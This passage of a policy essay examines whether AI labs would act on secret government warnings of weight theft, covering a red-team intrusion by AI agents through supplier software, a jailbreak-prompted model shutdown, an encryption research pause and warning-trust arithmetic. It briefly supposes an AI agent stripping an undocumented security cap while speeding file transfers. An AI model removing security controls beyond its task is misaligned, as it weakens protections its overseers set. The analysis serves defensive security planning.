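Published commitments offer some evidence on whether a change would last. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the protections the company promises to adopt as its models become more dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level of protection to a new model, which included limiting the bandwidth out of the systems that hold the weights, much like the traffic cap in the worked case. So at least one lab has adopted this kind of fix for reasons it could state publicly.

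About a week earlier, however, Anthropic had amended the policy so that the third level no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. One could see this as weakening the standard just before having to meet it, or as replacing a promise the company couldn't keep with one it could. Either way, Anthropic could change the standard on its own authority, but it had to do so in public, where critics could object. A security fix made for a classified reason is easier to weaken, because hardly anyone at the lab can point out that the danger remains.

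Anthropic told prospective investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Lawyers write such risk disclosures to cover every possibility, so this is weak evidence about what the company will do.

The restricted work areas at OpenAI and Meta are better evidence that leaders will accept a continuing nuisance. OpenAI also puts private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, according to Constantin, and Meta's rules inconvenience even senior vice-presidents. But a closed door delays employees by a few minutes a day and doesn't hold up a training run. A wall is also harder to remove by accident than a software restriction, which can disappear without anyone deciding to drop it.

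Suppose the invented lab cuts the number of people and AI agents who can reach the weights from 100 to 20. If it then grants five exceptions a month and withdraws one, the list will be back to 100 in 20 months, even if each exception is reasonable. A traffic cap could disappear sooner, because labs keep building new clusters of machines, and a setting that isn't in the standard configuration won't be copied to them. An AI agent told to speed up file transfers might also remove a cap that has no recorded reason. The security chief can reduce this risk by putting the cap in the standard configuration, giving a public reason for it there, and requiring two people to approve any change.

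### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 Anthropic had to respond quickly to a test intrusion by Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency. Cathedral used AI agents to look for ways into the company, under a program that lets outside researchers test Anthropic's systems. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. Cathedral's draft report says they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says they never reached customer conversations, source code or model weights.

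Anthropic also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. It disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, and it informed federal officials, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of Washington Post reporting. An Anthropic spokesperson added that Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into the company's own software before turning to the suppliers' tools.

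The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and didn't disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. It sells security tools to the government and businesses, so it benefits from an alarming result. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, although many companies struggle with this.

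The same-day response suggests that a lab can act fast and put up with some disruption. But Anthropic had its own monitoring alerts and a report that its engineers could read, and the security chief in the worked case has neither. Anthropic also switched off business software, which is much less disruptive than pausing the training of a new model.

The intrusion also shows how a lab could give away a secret response. If the security chief plans the hunt in a recorded meeting, an intruder with access like Cathedral's could read the transcript. The engineer accused of planting the device at OpenAI, who has pleaded not guilty, allegedly used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. A similar tool at the invented lab might find a calendar entry for the security chief's visit to a government office.

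### Why a lab might act faster than an older company

An electricity company may have equipment at thousands of sites, some of it decades old and maintained by outside contractors. A leading AI lab has many machines too, but it tends to manage them centrally, so one change to the standard configuration can reach thousands of servers. AI agents can write the change, test it and watch for faults. The lab's leaders also don't need persuading that foreign governments want their models, since they have said so publicly.

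The labs' response to weaknesses in encryption supports this. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies are replacing the vulnerable methods in their own systems. They had expected this to take several years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027 and to complete critical systems sooner. The work isn't finished, but the plans are specific, expensive and hard to undo by accident.

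Unlike in the worked case, these companies discovered the danger themselves, so their leaders could ask their own mathematicians how sure they were. An executive who has to rely on a colleague's unexplained request will reasonably move more slowly.

Central control also makes mistakes more damaging. An electricity company that misconfigures one substation can keep running the others, but if the invented lab rebuilds its only build system badly, every team may have to stop work at once. The chief executive may therefore want more evidence before approving the rebuild.

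### Trust in the agency that warns

By December 2026 at least one leading lab had good reasons to be wary of the government. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic sued and won a temporary order against part of the government's action. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan 2026) reports that the company still listed the Pentagon among the risks to its business in October. The NSA, the agency best placed to warn Anthropic of a theft, is part of the department that made the designation.

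The June order that took two of Anthropic's models offline did more damage. The government issued it because of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision and said the jailbreak was narrow. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes the episode in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) as a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went, without an agreed set of facts. She thinks the government's use of its powers looked punitive and arbitrary, and that trust between the government and the labs is now low.

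A dispute over cryptography followed. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told officials that they hadn't broken modern encryption but might plausibly be able to with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly out of fear that China might steal it. VandeHei wasn't sure that all of them had stopped, but two people told Reuters that all three had done so at the NSA's request. They said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had stopped in November.

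The public statements are more guarded. The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause. It describes "close consultation on what to disclose and when" with the government, and it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. NSA disputed the reports on December 8 (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a pause in one field of research needn't slow AI in general.

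If the Reuters account is right, the pause is the best available evidence for the fifth premise. Three labs accepted a delay at an agency's request, and at Anthropic the delay had lasted nearly two months. But the labs already knew about the discoveries that worried the agency, and each could see that its main rivals had been asked to stop too. In the worked case, only one lab has to stop, and its leaders can't see the evidence.

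The pause also bears on the third premise. Researchers were frustrated, and within about two months people familiar with the matter were describing the pause to reporters. No informant seems to have been at risk in this case. But if an unexplained order to stop training leaked this way, the thief could learn of it from the news.

Officials also gave the public two different descriptions of the danger. On December 2, NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true if the threat is serious but not immediate. Still, a security chief who hears officials say "probably" in a secure room can't compare that with a second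 statement, as the public could.

### Testing a secret claim

An agency that warns a lab may want other things from it. NSA was considering a requirement that it get the first look at important AI findings in code-breaking, according to the Reuters story. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He compares NSA's hidden scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of its caution about encryption. A security chief might reasonably wonder whether a warning is also meant to slow the lab down.

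Distrust can greatly weaken a warning. Suppose the security chief thinks there is a 5% chance of an undetected theft in a given month, and that the agency would warn the lab about half of such thefts. If the agency gives a mistaken or exaggerated warning in only 0.5% of months without a theft, a warning should raise the chief's estimate of the chance of theft to about 84%. If the chief has come to distrust the agency and puts that rate at 5%, the same warning raises the estimate to only about 34%.

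The agency can restore the chief's confidence in the warning by giving a detail that the chief can check. Suppose officials name an internal file, and the chief thinks they would be ten times as likely to know the name if the theft were real. The estimate then goes back up to 84%. The chief should choose the question and ask about something the lab has never shared with the government, because officials may have learned other details while testing the lab's models. A correct answer would show that somebody had obtained the information, but not who. Officials may also refuse to answer to protect their source, so a refusal is only weak evidence that the warning is false.

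A lab can plant a different harmless false detail, such as an invented project name, in each of its important systems. If one of these details turns up in the agency's intelligence, the chief learns which system the thief has read. The chief has to plant the details before the theft and keep the list of them off the lab's network.

The agency's requests can also help the chief judge a warning. NSA gains little if a lab replaces the keys to its build system, so it would have little reason to give a false warning to make that happen. The chief should be more skeptical if officials also want a copy of the lab's logs, the removal of its foreign engineers or a delay in launching its next model. Those requests may be justified, but each could serve another purpose, and the chief can ask for separate evidence for each.

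A doubtful warning can still justify a lot of work. Under the earlier assumptions, if the chief puts the chance that an intruder is still inside at 34%, a full repair is worth about 18 days of delay. There is no public evidence that an American agency has invented a theft to influence an AI lab, and honest error seems more likely. The disputes have not ended cooperation either. Anthropic reported its cryptographic findings to the government after both the Pentagon's designation and the June order, and it also told officials about the Cathedral intrusion.

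### Proposals for improving the odds

Several proposals would make warnings more useful, mostly by making the first three premises more likely to hold. If each of the six premises has an 80% chance of holding, raising one to 95% lifts the overall chance from 26% to about 31%. But if the chance that leaders accept the delay is only 30% and the others stay at 80%, the overall chance is about 10%, and guaranteeing that the warning reaches the right person would raise it only to 12%. A proposal to help warnings arrive is worth much less if the lab is unlikely to act on them.

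If a lab cleared more staff, an agency would be more likely to find a cleared employee who understands the build system. But clearances can divide a lab. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to read it. The companies would have to seek exemptions or keep important research to American staff. A lab that cleared a large part of its security team could have the same problem.

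In 2018 the Council on Foreign Relations published a proposal by Robert Knake for a classified network linking the government to critical infrastructure companies. The model was DIBNET-S, which the Pentagon runs for defense contractors. Knake wanted intelligence agencies to give priority to collecting intelligence on threats to these companies, and to let the companies help decide what to look for. The government would clear the companies' cyber intelligence teams first and make some use of the background checks that employers already do.

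Knake would also have let companies join without clearing their chief executives or directors, many of whom were unwilling to go through the background check. A lab could then join more easily, but the person who has to approve a pause in training still couldn't hear the reason for it. The network would deliver classified information to a secure room at the lab, but most of the people who could use it wouldn't have access to that room. According to a later article from the Council on Foreign Relations, the contractors' network proved valuable mainly for collaboration among its members, although its creators had expected the classified information to matter most. Knake (2019) testified that unclassified programs, commercial products and industry groups together met most companies' needs. A lab facing a foreign intelligence service may be an exception.

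Hersman wants a standing AI Threat Fusion Center where the government and the labs would exchange classified and company information. It would have its own secure rooms and classified computers. Because she expects clearances to remain slow and limited to US citizens, she would rely on a small core of cleared experts, one-time read-ins for others, tear lines, and classifications lowered on a schedule. Firewalls would stop officials from using what a company shared to punish it.

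Such a center could help the security chief a good deal. Experts there could study the lab's records alongside the intelligence, and lowering classifications over time might free the engineers from secrecy once the source was no longer in danger. The firewalls are the weak point, because a lab would be telling the government about its vulnerabilities soon after the government had forced another lab's models offline, and a future administration might not respect the promise to keep the firewalls in place. Hersman's proposal to include the companies in the governing structure would help, but the companies would also need legal protection. She would also start with biological threats, so a center built to her plan might not deal with stolen weights for some time.

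In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to speed up clearances for people in the industry and to set up classified channels between the labs and the intelligence agencies. These changes would help most at a lab where nobody is cleared to receive a warning. In the worked case, the security chief already has a clearance and has heard the warning. A secure line to the agency would save trips to government premises, which could be valuable during a hunt, but it wouldn't let the chief tell the engineers anything more.

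**Quick unclassified advisories**, such as the September 2026 one on distillation, can reach every engineer at once. National Intelligence University (2024) argues that declassifying timely, usable intelligence helps companies deal with threats they share with the government. Former officials quoted in CyberScoop's *Why businesses ignore the U.S. government’s information sharing programs* said widespread overclassification made sharing programs less effective. But advisories work best for threats companies can also see for themselves, as the victims of distillation could. In the worked case, the agency may have nothing useful it can safely declassify.

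A lab could protect its weights so well that it rarely needs to be told about a theft. Unlike the other proposals, this would let the lab explain every measure to its engineers and wouldn't require it to trust an agency. It also deals with the last two premises directly, since leaders would accept the cost in advance and could build the protections into each new cluster.

This protection slows the lab down every day, including in years when nobody tries to steal anything, while a rival that skips it can move faster. A rule that applied to every American lab would remove that disadvantage at home but not abroad. It would also take time, perhaps years by RAND's estimate, and the hypothetical lab will finish its next model in six weeks.
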